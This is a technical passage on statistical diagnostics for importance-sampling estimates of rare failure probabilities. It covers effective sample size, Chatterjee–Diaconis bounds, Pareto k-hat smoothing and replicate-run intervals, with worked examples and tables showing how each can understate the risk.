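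Agarwal and colleagues use Kong's original ratio and estimate both of its variances for the function and estimator in use, so their effective sample size can exceed n. They stop sampling when it passes a bound that the tester can compute beforehand. For a single quantity at 95% confidence, the bound is 15.4/ε², where ε is the permitted width of the interval divided by the standard deviation of f under the target. For a rare failure with probability p, that standard deviation is about √p. A 10% relative standard error at p = 10⁻⁵ therefore requires an ε of about 0.0012 and an effective sample size of ten million, which is the number of plain draws needed for the same precision.

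They prove that coverage at the stopping time approaches the stated level as ε shrinks, if the variance is finite. But the rule estimates that variance from the same draws, so it can stop too early if the draws have missed the largest weights. They therefore impose a minimum number of draws and advise choosing a good proposal first.

Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, use the effective sample size (ESS) to widen the normal interval. They multiply n by roughly 1 − 1/ESS before computing the standard error. They test four versions of ESS: n_e, n_f, and the reciprocal of the largest draw's share of either w or w|f|. In simulations with a known answer, each repeated 2,000 times, the normal interval undercovered at sample sizes up to about 10,000. All four corrections improved coverage. The best one, based on the largest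 share of w|f|, reached the stated coverage with up to 60 times fewer draws on average.

Their simulations used normal targets no wider than the normal proposal, so every moment of the weights was finite. The gain is small when the weights have heavier tails. In the narrow-proposal example at θ = 5, the largest of 1,000 weights is typically about 10% of their total, and the best correction widens the interval by 12%. By the same rough calculation as in the previous section, this raises coverage from 47% to 51%.

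### Required sample size from the two distributions

The exp(D) rule from the previous section needs no sample, only the target and the proposal. D, the average log weight under the target, is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a rare failure, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, use the target restricted to failures. Let D_F be the average of log(Z/p) over failures drawn from the target. With n = exp(D_F + t) draws, for t ≥ 0, the average relative error |p̂/p − 1| is at most

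e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log(Z/p) > D_F + t/2),

where P also refers to failures drawn from the target. With n = exp(D_F − t) draws, the chance that the estimate reaches even a fraction 1 − δ of p is at most

e^(−t/2) + P(log(Z/p) ≤ D_F − t/2)/(1 − δ).

Together the two bounds imply that about exp(D_F) draws are both necessary and sufficient if log(Z/p) stays close to its average. This is plausible for long outputs, whose log weight is a sum over many tokens. Even then, the bounds determine the sample size only on a logarithmic scale. Owen calculated that, for 95% confidence, Chatterjee and Diaconis's corresponding theorem for the self-normalised estimator requires a sample size of 6.55 × 10¹² times the exponential of the divergence. They say that their bounds may not be tight and that they did not try to make them useful to practitioners.

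The condition fails in the narrow-proposal example, where D_F = θ − 1 − ln θ. At θ = 5, the rule of thumb exp(D_F) gives 11 draws, but a quarter of the mean comes from values beyond the typical largest of 1,000 draws. The rule gives too few because log(Z/p) has a standard deviation of 4 among real failures, more than its average of 2.4. The full bound accounts for this spread and guarantees an average error of 10% only at about 2 × 10¹⁸ draws.

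An older approach uses the chi-square divergence between the whole target and the whole proposal. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, write ρ = 1 + χ², which equals E_q[w²] for exact weights, so the effective sample size n_e is roughly n/ρ. For any function with values between −1 and 1, the mean squared error of the self-normalised estimate is at most 4ρ/n. This bound needs no assumption about concentration, but it limits the absolute error, not the relative error. For a probability p = 10⁻⁵, guaranteeing a root mean squared error of 10% of p through this bound takes 4 × 10¹² ρ draws, far more than plain Monte Carlo needs.

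Sanz-Alonso and Wang also prove a converse. If the variance of the weight over target draws stays below ρ² as target and proposal move apart, a sample size that grows only as a power of ρ with exponent below 1 fails for some bounded function. Without this condition, ρ can greatly overstate the sample size needed. It is never smaller than the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) notes, and can be much larger. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider the number of heads in 100 tosses, with a target coin that lands heads 70% of the time and a fair coin as the proposal. The Kullback–Leibler rule gives about 3,700 draws, and the chi-square rule gives about 2.8 million.

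For the narrow-proposal example at θ = 5, one rule gives 11 draws and the other gives infinitely many, because the chi-square divergence between real failures and the proposal is infinite. Neither helps predict the 10¹⁰ draws needed to reduce the missing share of the mean to 1%. In practice, a tester also rarely knows either divergence.

### A small estimated variance proves little

When the divergence is unknown, testers often sample until v_n, the estimated variance of the average (essentially s²/n), is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this rule is unsound in principle. They show that for every ε > 0 there is a sample size n ≤ ε⁻² · 2^(1 + ε⁻³) at which v_n is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. The same n works for every target, every proposal that covers it, and every function whose mean square under the target is at most 1. Some of these problems need far more than n draws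 for an accurate estimate, so a small v_n cannot establish accuracy.

The theorem also applies to estimates of a failure probability p. If the target is restricted to failures and f is 1 everywhere, v_n is the squared standard error divided by p². At ε = 0.1, the standard error is below 32% of p with probability at least 60%, whatever the proposal.

At ε = 0.1, the guarantee's upper limit on n is about 2 × 10³⁰³, which is far too large to be practical. The theorem gives no guarantee for ε of 0.25 or more, because 1 − 4ε is no longer positive. Chatterjee and Diaconis do not know whether a much smaller limit would do. They suspect that self-normalised diagnostics, which include the effective sample size, have the same problem, but they have no proof. The coin example is more persuasive in practice, because the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small at all sample sizes up to a million,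 including those where the actual error was large.

### The share of the largest weight

Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a different diagnostic, the largest weight divided by the sum of all the weights,

Q_n = max wᵢ / Σwᵢ.

The tester repeats the whole sample several times, averages Q_n to estimate its expected value q_n, and accepts n as large enough if q_n is below a threshold such as 0.01. Because Q_n always lies between 0 and 1, a moderate number of repetitions gives a reliable average, but each repetition needs n new draws. In the coin example, with 500 repetitions at each n, q_n was stable and correctly showed that the smaller samples were inadequate. For random non-crossing paths on a 10 × 10 grid, a problem Donald Knuth studied, q_n was above 0.2 at 1,000 draws and began to get small at around 10,000.

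For a failure probability, the share is more naturally computed from the weighted failures Z than from w, for the same reason that favours n_f. In the narrow-proposal example, the largest draw typically has a share of about (1 − k)n^(−(1−k)), while the values beyond it, which the sample lacks, contribute n^(−(1−k)) of the mean. The share of the largest draw therefore shrinks at the same rate as the missing part of the mean but underestimates it by a factor of 1/(1 − k).

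| Tail index k | Draws until the largest share is 1% | Share of the mean still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 2% |
| 0.7 | 84,000 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 3.2 × 10⁶ | 5% |
| 0.9 | 10¹⁰ | 10% |

A threshold of 1% is thus a fairly strict test of the estimate's accuracy, but a much weaker test of the interval's coverage. At k = 0.8, a tester who waits for 3.2 million draws still gets a normal interval that contains the true value only about half the time.

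Chatterjee and Diaconis prove in full generality that q_n must be small if the average error is small, so a large q_n is a real warning. However, the bound is very weak. Apart from an unknown constant, it is log log(1/e)/log(1/e) for an average error e, which falls to 0.01 only when e is about 10⁻²⁸¹. They also show that a small q_n implies accuracy for certain large systems from statistical physics, assuming no abrupt phase transition between the proposal and the target. For other problems, they offer a heuristic argument and expect the diagnostic to work in many natural cases.

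They also give a case where it fails. The proposal picks one of N inputs uniformly. The target puts slightly more than half of its probability on the last input and spreads the rest evenly over the others. The last input then has weight (N + 1)/2, and every other input has weight 1/2. Suppose that N is a million, every input counts as a failure, and the tester draws 1,000. With probability 99.9%, the sample does not contain the last input. The largest share is then 0.1%, both effective sample sizes are 1,000, and the estimated standard error is zero, but the estimate is 0.5 and the true value is 1. Repeating the sample hardly helps, since q_n is still only about 0.2%. The average weight would reveal the error here, because exact weights average 1 under a proposal that covers the whole target. This check is not available for a proposal that produces only failures, because its weights average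 p, which the tester is trying to find.

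## Estimating the tail of the weights with the Pareto k-hat

A single draw can change the effective sample size and the share of the largest weight several-fold. The k-hat diagnostic uses more of the sample by fitting a curve to the largest weights, often a few hundred of them, and estimating the tail index k from the curve's shape. The method comes from extreme value theory, which climate scientists and insurers use to estimate the probability of a heatwave or claim larger than any on record.

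### Excesses over a high threshold

Choose a high threshold u and keep only the weights above it. The excess of such a weight is Y = W − u. For a wide class of distributions, the excesses over a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which has density

f(y) = (1/σ) · (1 + ky/σ)^(−1/k − 1) for y ≥ 0.

Here σ is the scale parameter and k is the shape parameter. For positive k the tail falls like y^(−1/k), so k is the tail index. At k = 0 the density becomes exponential, and for negative k the distribution ends at y = −σ/k.

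This family appears because it keeps its form when the threshold rises. Among draws whose excess is more than v,

P(Y > v + y | Y > v) = (1 + ky/(σ + kv))^(−1/k),

which is a generalised Pareto distribution with the same k and the larger scale σ + kv (smaller if k is negative). If the excesses settle into a limiting shape as the threshold rises, that shape can't change when the threshold rises further, and only the generalised Pareto family has this property. Smith and Weissman, in *Extreme Values*, credit Pickands with proving that such a limit exists exactly when the largest of n draws also has a limit distribution after suitable centring and scaling. Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, describes the condition as one that all common continuous distributions satisfy.

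In the narrow-proposal example, the generalized Pareto fit is exact at every threshold u, with shape k = 1 − 1/θ and scale ku. In most other problems the tester cannot verify the condition, and Vehtari and colleagues adopt it as a working assumption.

### Tests for finite variance

Early users of the theory wanted to know whether the weights have finite variance, which means k is below 1/2. In 1993 Monahan built a test for this on the Hill estimator, which averages ln(W/u) over the m largest weights W, where u is the next largest weight. For an exact power law, ln(W/u) is exponential with mean k, so the average estimates k with a standard error of about k/√m. For n weights, Monahan set m to 2n^(1/3) or 4n^(1/3), which is 43 or 86 when n is 10,000.

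Koopman, Shephard and Creal (2007), in *Testing the assumptions behind importance sampling*, fitted the generalised Pareto distribution by maximum likelihood instead. They tested the null hypothesis k = 1/2, at the edge of finite variance, against larger k, so a small, uninformative sample usually lets the proposal pass. Monahan's null hypothesis is that the variance is infinite, so the same sample would not clear the proposal. A safety tester should therefore prefer Monahan's null hypothesis.

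They measured the power of their tests on a standard normal target with a narrower normal proposal, repeating each setting 10,000 times. Their likelihood-ratio test, at a nominal 5% level and fitted to the largest 10% of the weights, gave these results:

| Tail index k | Rejections, 10,000 draws | Rejections, 100,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 8% | 22% |
| 0.6 | 34% | 99% |
| 0.75 | 76% | 100% |

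With only the largest 1% of 10,000 weights, the test detected k = 0.75 in 34% of samples. Lowering the threshold gives the fit more data, but some of that data comes from the body of the distribution instead of the tail. When Koopman and colleagues used the largest half of the weights, the test rejected 47% of samples of 10,000 at k = 0.5, where it should reject 5%.

Their Wald test, which compares the fitted k with 1/2, appeared to have the most power. But its results depended more on the threshold than those of the likelihood-ratio test, so they advise computing more than one statistic. With 100,000 draws at k = 0.75, the Wald test rejected the null hypothesis in every sample when fitted to the largest 10% of the weights, but in only 1% of samples when fitted to the largest 1%. The printed formula probably explains this, because it mistakenly divides by the standard error of the scale σ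 instead of that of the shape k. Multiplying all the weights by a constant therefore changes the Wald statistic, but not the likelihood-ratio statistic.

The paper's main application is a model of daily S&P 500 returns, whose likelihood is an integral over 5,693 unknown daily volatilities. The estimates of k from 100,000 draws were roughly 0.75 to 0.9 with normal shocks and 0.2 to 0.35 with heavier-tailed shocks. With only 818 days of data, the tests no longer rejected finite variance for either version of the model.

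### Fitting and smoothing the tail

For a tester with a fixed budget, the size of the error at the current n matters more than whether the variance is finite. Vehtari and colleagues designed Pareto smoothed importance sampling with that error in mind. The method has five steps.

1. Take the M largest weights, where M is the smaller of n/5 and 3√n, rounded down. This is 20 weights at 100 draws, 94 at 1,000 and 300 at 10,000. The threshold u is the largest weight outside this group.
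2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the M excesses with a method that Zhang and Stephens published in 2009. For a fixed ratio b = k/σ, the likeliest k is the average of ln(1 + by) over the excesses, so only b remains unknown. The method averages b over a grid of values, using the likelihood and a weak prior derived from the data, and computes k and σ from the result.
3. Pull the fitted k towards 0.5, as if ten more tail draws had given that value: k-hat = (M · k_fit + 10 · 0.5)/(M + 10).
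4. Replace the M weights, from smallest to largest, by the fitted quantiles u + (σ/k)[(1 − (z − ½)/M)^(−k) − 1] for z = 1, …, M. These approximate the values that M ordered draws from the fitted tail would take on average.
5. Lower any replacement that exceeds the largest raw weight to that weight.

The authors chose the rule for M mostly from experiments and found that its exact form hardly matters. The prior in step 3 makes k-hat less variable in small samples. It supplies a third of the information with 100 draws and about a tenth with 1,000.

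The three samples of 1,000 draws at θ = 5 differ only in their largest value (40, 87 or 400). Their effective sample sizes are 111, 60 and 8, but their k-hats are close together, at roughly 0.72, 0.76 and 0.83 under a large-sample approximation to the fit. All three k-hats exceed 0.67, the warning threshold for this sample size. Smoothing cuts the value of 400 to about 90, which lowers that sample's estimate from 1.15 to about 0.84 times the true value. The lowest estimate, from the sample whose largest value is 40, stays at about 0.79 because step 5 prevents any replacement above 40. Smoothing thus removes very high estimates but does little for low ones, which are more common and more dangerous.

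The authors prove that, under mild conditions and with k and σ fixed in advance, the smoothed estimate converges to the true value and its variance goes to zero. They write that it is an open question whether its distribution also becomes normal, so only experiments and heuristics support a normal interval around the smoothed estimate.

### The minimum sample size and the threshold

Since the smoothed weights stop near the largest value that n draws would typically produce, Vehtari and colleagues treat smoothing as a form of truncation. For k well above 1/2, both the bias and the standard deviation of the average then shrink like n^(−(1−k)). Setting this factor to 10% gives their minimum sample size,

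n_min = 10^(1/(1−k)).

They call the 10 an ad hoc choice that their experiments support. In the narrow-proposal example it has an exact meaning. The share of the mean beyond the typical largest draw is n^(−(1−k)), and at the minimum sample size this is

(10^(1/(1−k)))^(−(1−k)) = 10^(−1) = 10%.

A sample that barely meets the requirement therefore lacks the draws that would contribute a tenth of the failure probability. Reducing this missing share to 1% requires squaring the minimum sample size.

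Solving for k turns the minimum sample size into a limit on k-hat, 1 − 1/log₁₀(n). The threshold in the 2024 version of the method is

min(1 − 1/log₁₀(n), 0.7),

which is 0.5 at 100 draws, 0.62 at 400 and 0.67 at 1,000, and stays at 0.7 from about 2,200 draws upwards. Earlier versions had a fixed threshold of 0.7, which is too lenient for small samples. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) uses the newer rule.

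The cap at 0.7 concerns the standard error. With 100,000 draws, an estimate at k = 0.8 may well be accurate enough, but its bias now outweighs its random variation, and the standard error measures only the random variation. A calculation for the narrow-proposal example also shows bias overtaking random variation. If the draws are at evenly spaced quantiles of R, which is nearly what smoothing produces when the fit is perfect, the estimate is too low by a number of standard errors that depends on k and hardly at all on n.

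| Tail index k | Minimum sample size | Factor in draws that halves the error | Shortfall of the estimate, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 320 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 2,200 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 100,000 | 32 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 10¹⁰ | 1,000 | 3.8 |

An interval of 1.96 standard errors can absorb a shortfall of 0.8, leaves little room at 1.5 and has no chance at 3.8.

Below the threshold, the authors recommend the usual standard error, computed from the smoothed weights. For the self-normalised estimator, its square is Σ w̃ᵢ²(fᵢ − p̃)², where w̃ᵢ is a smoothed weight divided by the sum of the smoothed weights, and fᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. For the ordinary estimator, the standard error is s/√n, with s computed from the smoothed values of Z.

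The third column of the table comes from their convergence-rate diagnostic. They describe the error as shrinking like n^(−α/2), where n is the number of draws and α = 1 is the rate under the central limit theorem. For k well above 1/2, α is 2(1 − k). At k = 1/2 it is 1 − 1/ln(n), or 0.89 at 10,000 draws, so at realistic sample sizes the rate changes gradually as k passes 1/2. Halving the error takes 4^(1/α) times as many draws. Vehtari warns in *Pareto-k̂ as practical pre-asymptotic diagnostic of Monte Carlo estimates* that no increase in sample size helps when k-hat is above 1.

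The documentation for the statistical software Stan includes an example with Student-t variables, whose tail index is 1 divided by the degrees of freedom. With 1.5 degrees of freedom, the true k is 0.67. From 4,000 draws, k-hat was 0.69 and α was 0.60, so halving the error takes ten times as many draws. From the first 400 draws, k-hat was 0.64, slightly above the threshold of 0.62, and the minimum sample size was about 560.

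Vehtari and colleagues also convert k-hat into an approximate effective sample size, n/10^(k/(1−k)). This equals 10 at the minimum sample size, whatever the value of k. It is 0.1 for the narrow-proposal example at θ = 5 with 1,000 draws, while the usual formula typically gives 60.

### Tests of the method

The authors tested smoothing on the exponential pair behind the narrow-proposal example, with θ from 1.3 to 10 and 100 to 100,000 draws, and simulated each setting 1,000 times. One of their tasks was to estimate the mean of the weights, which is the same calculation as estimating p when every draw fails. Smoothing gave a smaller root mean squared error than the raw weights in every setting. The standard error matched the actual error up to k of about 0.7 and was too small beyond it. (Truncation by Ionides's rule did slightly better than smoothing at θ = 2 with intermediate sample sizes.)

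The same limit held on real data. One analysis used models to predict the levels of 105 proteins in 283 breast-tumour samples, and importance sampling, with 4,000 draws per model, to estimate how well each model would predict an unseen sample. Comparison with exact refits showed that the standard errors were accurate for k-hat below 0.7 and too small above it. The models with normal errors produced 352 cases above 0.7, and those with Student-t errors produced 53. Refitting the model for only these cases took 42 hours, against an estimated 125 days for every case.

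These comparisons are good evidence that the threshold separates usable standard errors from misleading ones. However, they measure the average size of the error, not how often an interval contains the true value. Because the errors are skewed, too many intervals can lie entirely below p even when the standard error has the right average size.

### Using only the failing draws

Most applications of k-hat use all the weights. For a failure probability, the tester should instead fit the tail of the weighted failures Z, the only values that affect the ordinary estimate. Vehtari and colleagues describe a version of k-hat for this purpose, fitted to the product of the weight and the quantity of interest. For the self-normalised estimator, they take the larger of this k-hat and the one for the weights alone, because a heavy tail in either can make the ratio unreliable.

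They advise against smoothing the product itself, because smoothing the numerator and denominator separately biases the self-normalised estimate. The ordinary estimator has no random denominator, so the tester can smooth Z directly.

The tail-size rule needs a change, however. Suppose 100 of 10,000 draws fail. The standard rule selects the 300 largest values of Z, of which 200 are zeros, so the fit is meaningless. This happens whenever the share of failing draws is below 3/√n, which is 3% here. The tester should first discard the zeros and then apply the rule to the m failing draws, with M the smaller of m/5 and 3√m. For 100 failures, this leaves 20 draws for the fit.

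The tester should also apply the minimum sample size to the number of failures rather than the total number of draws. The estimate is the share of draws that fail times the average weight of a failing draw, and only the second factor has a heavy tail. At k = 0.6 the tester needs about 320 failures, which takes 32,000 draws if 1% of them fail. A proposal that makes failures common therefore helps both the diagnostic and the estimate.

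With very few failures, the prior mostly determines k-hat. With 25 failures, the fit uses five tail draws, while the prior counts as ten imaginary draws at k = 0.5 and so has twice their influence. The threshold for 25 draws is 0.28, and k-hat falls below it only if the fitted k, before the prior is applied, is below about −0.15. The diagnostic will therefore usually give a warning, which is appropriate for so small a sample.

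### The error of k-hat

In the large-sample theory that Koopman and colleagues use, the fitted shape has a standard error of (1 + k)/√M. M grows as the square root of the number of failing draws, so making this error ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many failures. The next table applies the formula to a true k of 0.8, includes the pull towards 0.5, and uses a normal approximation for the chance that k-hat falls below the threshold. The first row is only a rough guide because M is small there.

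| Failing draws | Tail draws M | Standard error of k-hat | Threshold | Chance of no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 94 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 18% |
| 100,000 | 948 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 5% |

The minimum sample size at k = 0.8 is 100,000, so the samples in the first three rows are too small, yet roughly a fifth to a quarter of them pass. Samples without very large weights are more likely to pass, and they also tend to give the lowest estimates. This link between passing and low estimates is unsafe in the same way as for the effective sample size, though much weaker, as the three samples at θ = 5 showed.

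False alarms also occur. When the true k is 0.5, the k-hat from a sample of 1,000 draws exceeds the threshold about 12% of the time. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* takes a k-hat above 0.5 as a sign of infinite variance, but k-hat has a standard error of 0.14 at this sample size, so a value such as 0.55 is poor evidence for either finite or infinite variance.

Vehtari and colleagues show how to compute an approximate posterior distribution for k from the same fit. They found no further benefit in using it as the diagnostic, but they consider it useful for judging what a larger sample could reveal. It seems worth reporting for a safety test, because a k-hat of 0.6 is much less certain when it comes from 20 tail draws than from 900. As another check, Koopman and colleagues suggest plotting the estimated shape and its confidence interval for many thresholds. In their application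 they used 50 thresholds, ranging from the largest 1% of the weights to the largest half. A steady rise or fall in the estimate suggests that the tail is not yet a power law.

### Tails that change shape

The k-hat diagnostic describes the tail over the range the sample reaches, and the tail further out may differ. Vehtari and colleagues compared three pairs of distributions, each with a proposal off-centre by 1.5 and somewhat too narrow.

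| Target and proposal | k-hat, 100 draws | k-hat, 100,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, normal | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Student-t with 20 and 21 degrees of freedom | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Student-t with 7 and 8 degrees of freedom | 0.64 | −0.28 |

In the last pair, the weights have an upper limit, which the larger sample reached and the smaller one did not. For the normal pair, the proposal's standard deviation is 0.8 times the target's, so the tail index is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 far enough out in the tail. Even 100,000 draws do not reach that part of the tail. Although the estimate has finite variance, at this sample size it behaves as it would at k = 0.66, so 0.66 is a more useful value than 0.36.

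The same applies to weights with a known but very high bound. In another experiment, the authors took 10,000 draws from a Student-t proposal with 7 degrees of freedom and a normal target with the same variance, and raised the number of dimensions from 1 to 1,024. The proposal has heavier tails than the target, so the weights are bounded and the true k is negative. In low dimensions k-hat was negative too. By 128 dimensions all but a few draws had weights of practically zero, and by 512 the error shrank only as n^(−1/4), so halving it took 16 times as many draws. In the highest dimensions k-hat exceeded 1. At 1,024 dimensions the bound on the weights is about 2 × 10⁷⁷, which corresponds to a factor of only 1.19 per dimension.

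Long texts probably behave similarly. The log weight of a text is a sum over its tokens, so the weight is often roughly log-normal. A log-normal variable has a tail index of zero, and all its moments are finite. But if the log weight has a standard deviation of 2, the upper tail of 10,000 draws resembles a generalised Pareto distribution with k of about 0.65. With a million draws, k falls to about 0.5. For 10,000 draws, k = 0.65 gives a good idea of the actual error, since about 4% of the mean lies beyond the typical largest draw and n^(−(1−k)) is also 4%. For the earlier text of 200 tokens with D = 10, the standard deviation is about 4.5, so more than three quarters of the mean lies beyond the typical largest of 10,000 draws, and k-hat would be around 1.5.

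The generalised Pareto distribution does not always fit the tail well enough for k-hat to work. *Bridge Sampling Diagnostics* (2025) applied k-hat to a related method for computing the normalising constants of Bayesian models. The k-hat estimates were high and changed with the number of tail draws used in the fit, and 0.7 was not a useful threshold. A log-normal type of tail fitted better, but a diagnostic based on it did not improve on a simple limit on the standard error.

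The tail of the weights can also become heavier beyond the largest sampled weights. Koopman and colleagues sampled from a normal proposal for a Student-t target with 20 degrees of freedom, which gives weights with infinite variance and a tail index of 1. With 100,000 draws and a fit to the largest 10% of the weights, the likelihood-ratio test rejected finite variance in only 6% of samples. Missing the heavy tail hardly matters for the average over the whole target, because inputs beyond the typical largest draw make up about 0.04% of the target, but it would matter a great deal if those inputs were the failures.

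Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that a sample can look light-tailed when the true tail is heavy. They cite a discrete example from Chatterjee and Diaconis in which one input has slightly more than half of the target probability. They report seeing such misleading samples in their own simulations and applications only when the sample size was very small. But most of those simulations and applications concern averages over a whole distribution. In rare-failure work, the quantity of interest may come entirely from a region that contributes almost nothing to such averages.

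## Repeating the whole estimate and comparing the runs

The diagnostics so far all use a single sample. A tester can also repeat the whole estimate several times with new random seeds and see how much the results differ. This is a good way to detect an unstable fitting stage, but a much weaker test for a heavy tail.

### The procedure

Most testers fit the proposal to a pilot sample before they draw the final one, and a full repetition includes both steps. Each of m runs starts from a new seed, fits its own proposal by the same rules, and draws n final inputs. Run j then gives an estimate p̂ⱼ and a reported standard error SEⱼ = sⱼ/√n. With p̄ as the average of the m estimates, the spread between runs is

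B = √( Σ (p̂ⱼ − p̄)² / (m − 1) ),

and its ratio to the reported standard errors is

G = B / √( Σ SEⱼ² / m ).

If the reported standard errors are right, G should be close to 1. How close depends on m, because B is estimated from only m numbers. The table assumes that the run estimates are normally distributed.

| Runs m | Standard error of B, relative to its true value | Middle 95% of values of B, if the true value is 1 | Multiplier for a 95% t-interval |
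|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 0.35 to 1.67 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 23% | 0.55 to 1.45 | 2.26 |
| 20 | 16% | 0.68 to 1.31 | 2.09 |

A ratio of 1.5 is unremarkable with five runs but a clear warning with 20.

Repeating only the final sampling leaves out the variation that comes from fitting. Chen and Choe estimated the probability, about 0.01, that the load on a wind-turbine blade exceeds a limit. They repeated the final sampling of 3,000 simulations 50 times but used the same pilot sample of 600 throughout, since each simulation takes about a minute. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.00044, which fell to 0.00036 when Chen and Choe added the pilot results to each estimate. This reduction doesn't show that the estimates became more accurate, because the pilot results were identical in all 50 runs and made up a sixth of each combined sample. Adding them would shrink the standard deviation by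 a sixth even if they were badly wrong, which accounts for the whole reduction. The same arithmetic reproduces the other three reductions in their tables.

### An interval from the run means

The run estimates also give a confidence interval that does not use the reported standard errors:

p̄ ± t · B/√m,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The interval assumes that the runs are independent, that each is unbiased, and that their estimates are roughly normal. The draws within a run may depend on each other in any way.

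How much non-normality matters follows from a formula that Owen (2025), in *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals comparable to those in Hall*, derived for a large number of runs. For a 95% interval,

coverage − 0.95 ≈ (0.117/m) · (0.14κ − 2.12γ²),

where γ is the skewness of the run estimates and κ their excess kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur on either side. Kurtosis alone raises coverage, while skewness lowers it. In the narrow-proposal example at θ = 1.25, averaging 1,000 draws reduces the skewness from 4.65 to 0.15, and ten runs lose less than 0.1 percentage points of coverage. If the run estimates were as skewed as an exponential variable (γ = 2, κ = 6), ten runs would give only about 86%.

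The main evidence for these intervals comes from randomised quasi-Monte Carlo, a method that replaces independent draws with evenly spread, randomly shifted points. In 2023, L'Ecuyer, Nakayama, Owen and Tuffin tested 2,400 settings, with 1,000 intervals in each. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) reports that the t-interval fell clearly short of 95% coverage in only three settings, compared with 81 for the bootstrap t and 1,698 for the percentile bootstrap. *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration* (2026) reports that all three t-interval failures used five replicates, and *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) recommends at least ten. *Algorithms and Scientific Software for Quasi-Monte Carlo, Fast Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) describes software that widens the interval by multiplying the standard error by a factor above 1, typically using about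 15 replicates.

This record does not carry over to heavy-tailed weights, because the t-interval does well when the replicate estimates are nearly symmetric.

### What the ratio reveals

With a fixed proposal and independent draws, G provides very little information about the tail. Suppose the tester pools all mn draws and deals them out again at random into m runs. Averaged over all possible deals, B² exactly equals the mean of SEⱼ² across runs, whatever values the draws have. G therefore tends to be near 1 whether or not the sample lacks the largest weights. Comparing B with the median reported standard error is more informative, because a single huge draw raises both B and the root mean square in the denominator of G but hardly affects the median.

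G is much more useful when each run fits its own proposal, because the fitted proposals may differ between runs. In *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, Gao and Karniadakis (2025) repeated the entire procedure 50 times on a problem with four separate failure regions. Each run fitted a four-component mixture in stages of 1,000 draws, until a measure of the remaining mismatch fell below a limit. That limit would have implied a relative standard error of about 5% if the proposal had matched the distribution it was fitted to. But in one setting, the standard deviation between runs was 118% of the mean.

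A rerun can also expose erratic weights. *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators* (2023) compared importance-sampling results from different random seeds, found that they disagreed, and traced the disagreement to single draws. In many cases, one of the 4,500 draws had more than 40% of the total weight.

A plot of the running mean shows the same problem within a run. After i draws, a new weighted failure of size M moves the mean by about M/i, so a very large one makes the curve jump suddenly and then drift down again. Vehtari and colleagues' plots of 100 runs show such jumps clearly, but a tester with one run may see none. In the narrow-proposal example at θ = 5, the chance of a jump of at least 10% of p is about 24% between 1,000 and 2,000 draws, and about 8% between 100,000 and 200,000. A tester should therefore expect a flat curve even when the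 estimate is still too low.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Suppose the tester makes ten runs of 1,000 draws at θ = 5. If their estimates fall at evenly spaced quantiles of the approximate stable distribution, they are, in units of p,

0.69, 0.73, 0.76, 0.79, 0.82, 0.85, 0.90, 0.96, 1.06 and 1.42.

Eight of the ten are too low, and their median is 0.83. Since each run is too low with probability of about 80%, five runs are all too low in a third of experiments, and ten runs in about 11%. The median of ten runs lies below the true value about 97% of the time. (The median-of-means estimator uses such a median deliberately, and accepts this bias as the price of resisting high outliers.)

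Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, explain why low runs resemble each other. They let the sample size grow as a power of 1/p while p goes to zero. If that power is too small, the estimate settles near the probability of a subset of the failures. In the narrow-proposal example, runs of 1,000 draws mostly produce failures in the same range, overshooting the threshold by less than 1.4.

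The run at 1.42 looks like an error, and a tester may be tempted to drop it.

| Runs used | Mean | Spread B | 95% t-interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.74 to 1.05 |
| Without the highest | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.75 to 0.93 |

With all ten runs, B is more than twice the median reported standard error of about 0.09, and the interval contains the true value. Without the highest run, B is only about 1.3 times the median, which could easily be chance, and the interval no longer contains the true value. Only the discarded run showed clearly how large the weights can be. Chen and Choe removed estimates above 1 before computing the average error of one of their methods. Although no probability can exceed 1, such estimates are part of the method's error and help make the method unbiased.

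The interval is unreliable even if you keep every run, because often none of the ten estimates is high enough for the interval to reach the true value. If nine of the estimates stay fixed and only the highest varies, the t-interval contains the true value in about 55% of experiments, only slightly more often than the normal interval.

Gao and Karniadakis give a striking example of runs that agree on a wrong answer. Their second problem has three failure regions, one of which becomes harder to find as the threshold rises. With a mixture of three components, 50 runs gave these results:

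| Threshold | Spread between runs, relative to their mean | Error of the mean of 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 61% | 2% |
| 3.5 | 32% | 15% |
| 4.0 | 18% | 23% |
| 4.5 | 7% | 24% |

As the threshold rises, the spread between runs shrinks but the error grows, because the runs consistently miss the third region at the higher thresholds. At a threshold of 4.5, a t-interval from all 50 runs would extend only about 2% to either side of a mean that is 24% off.

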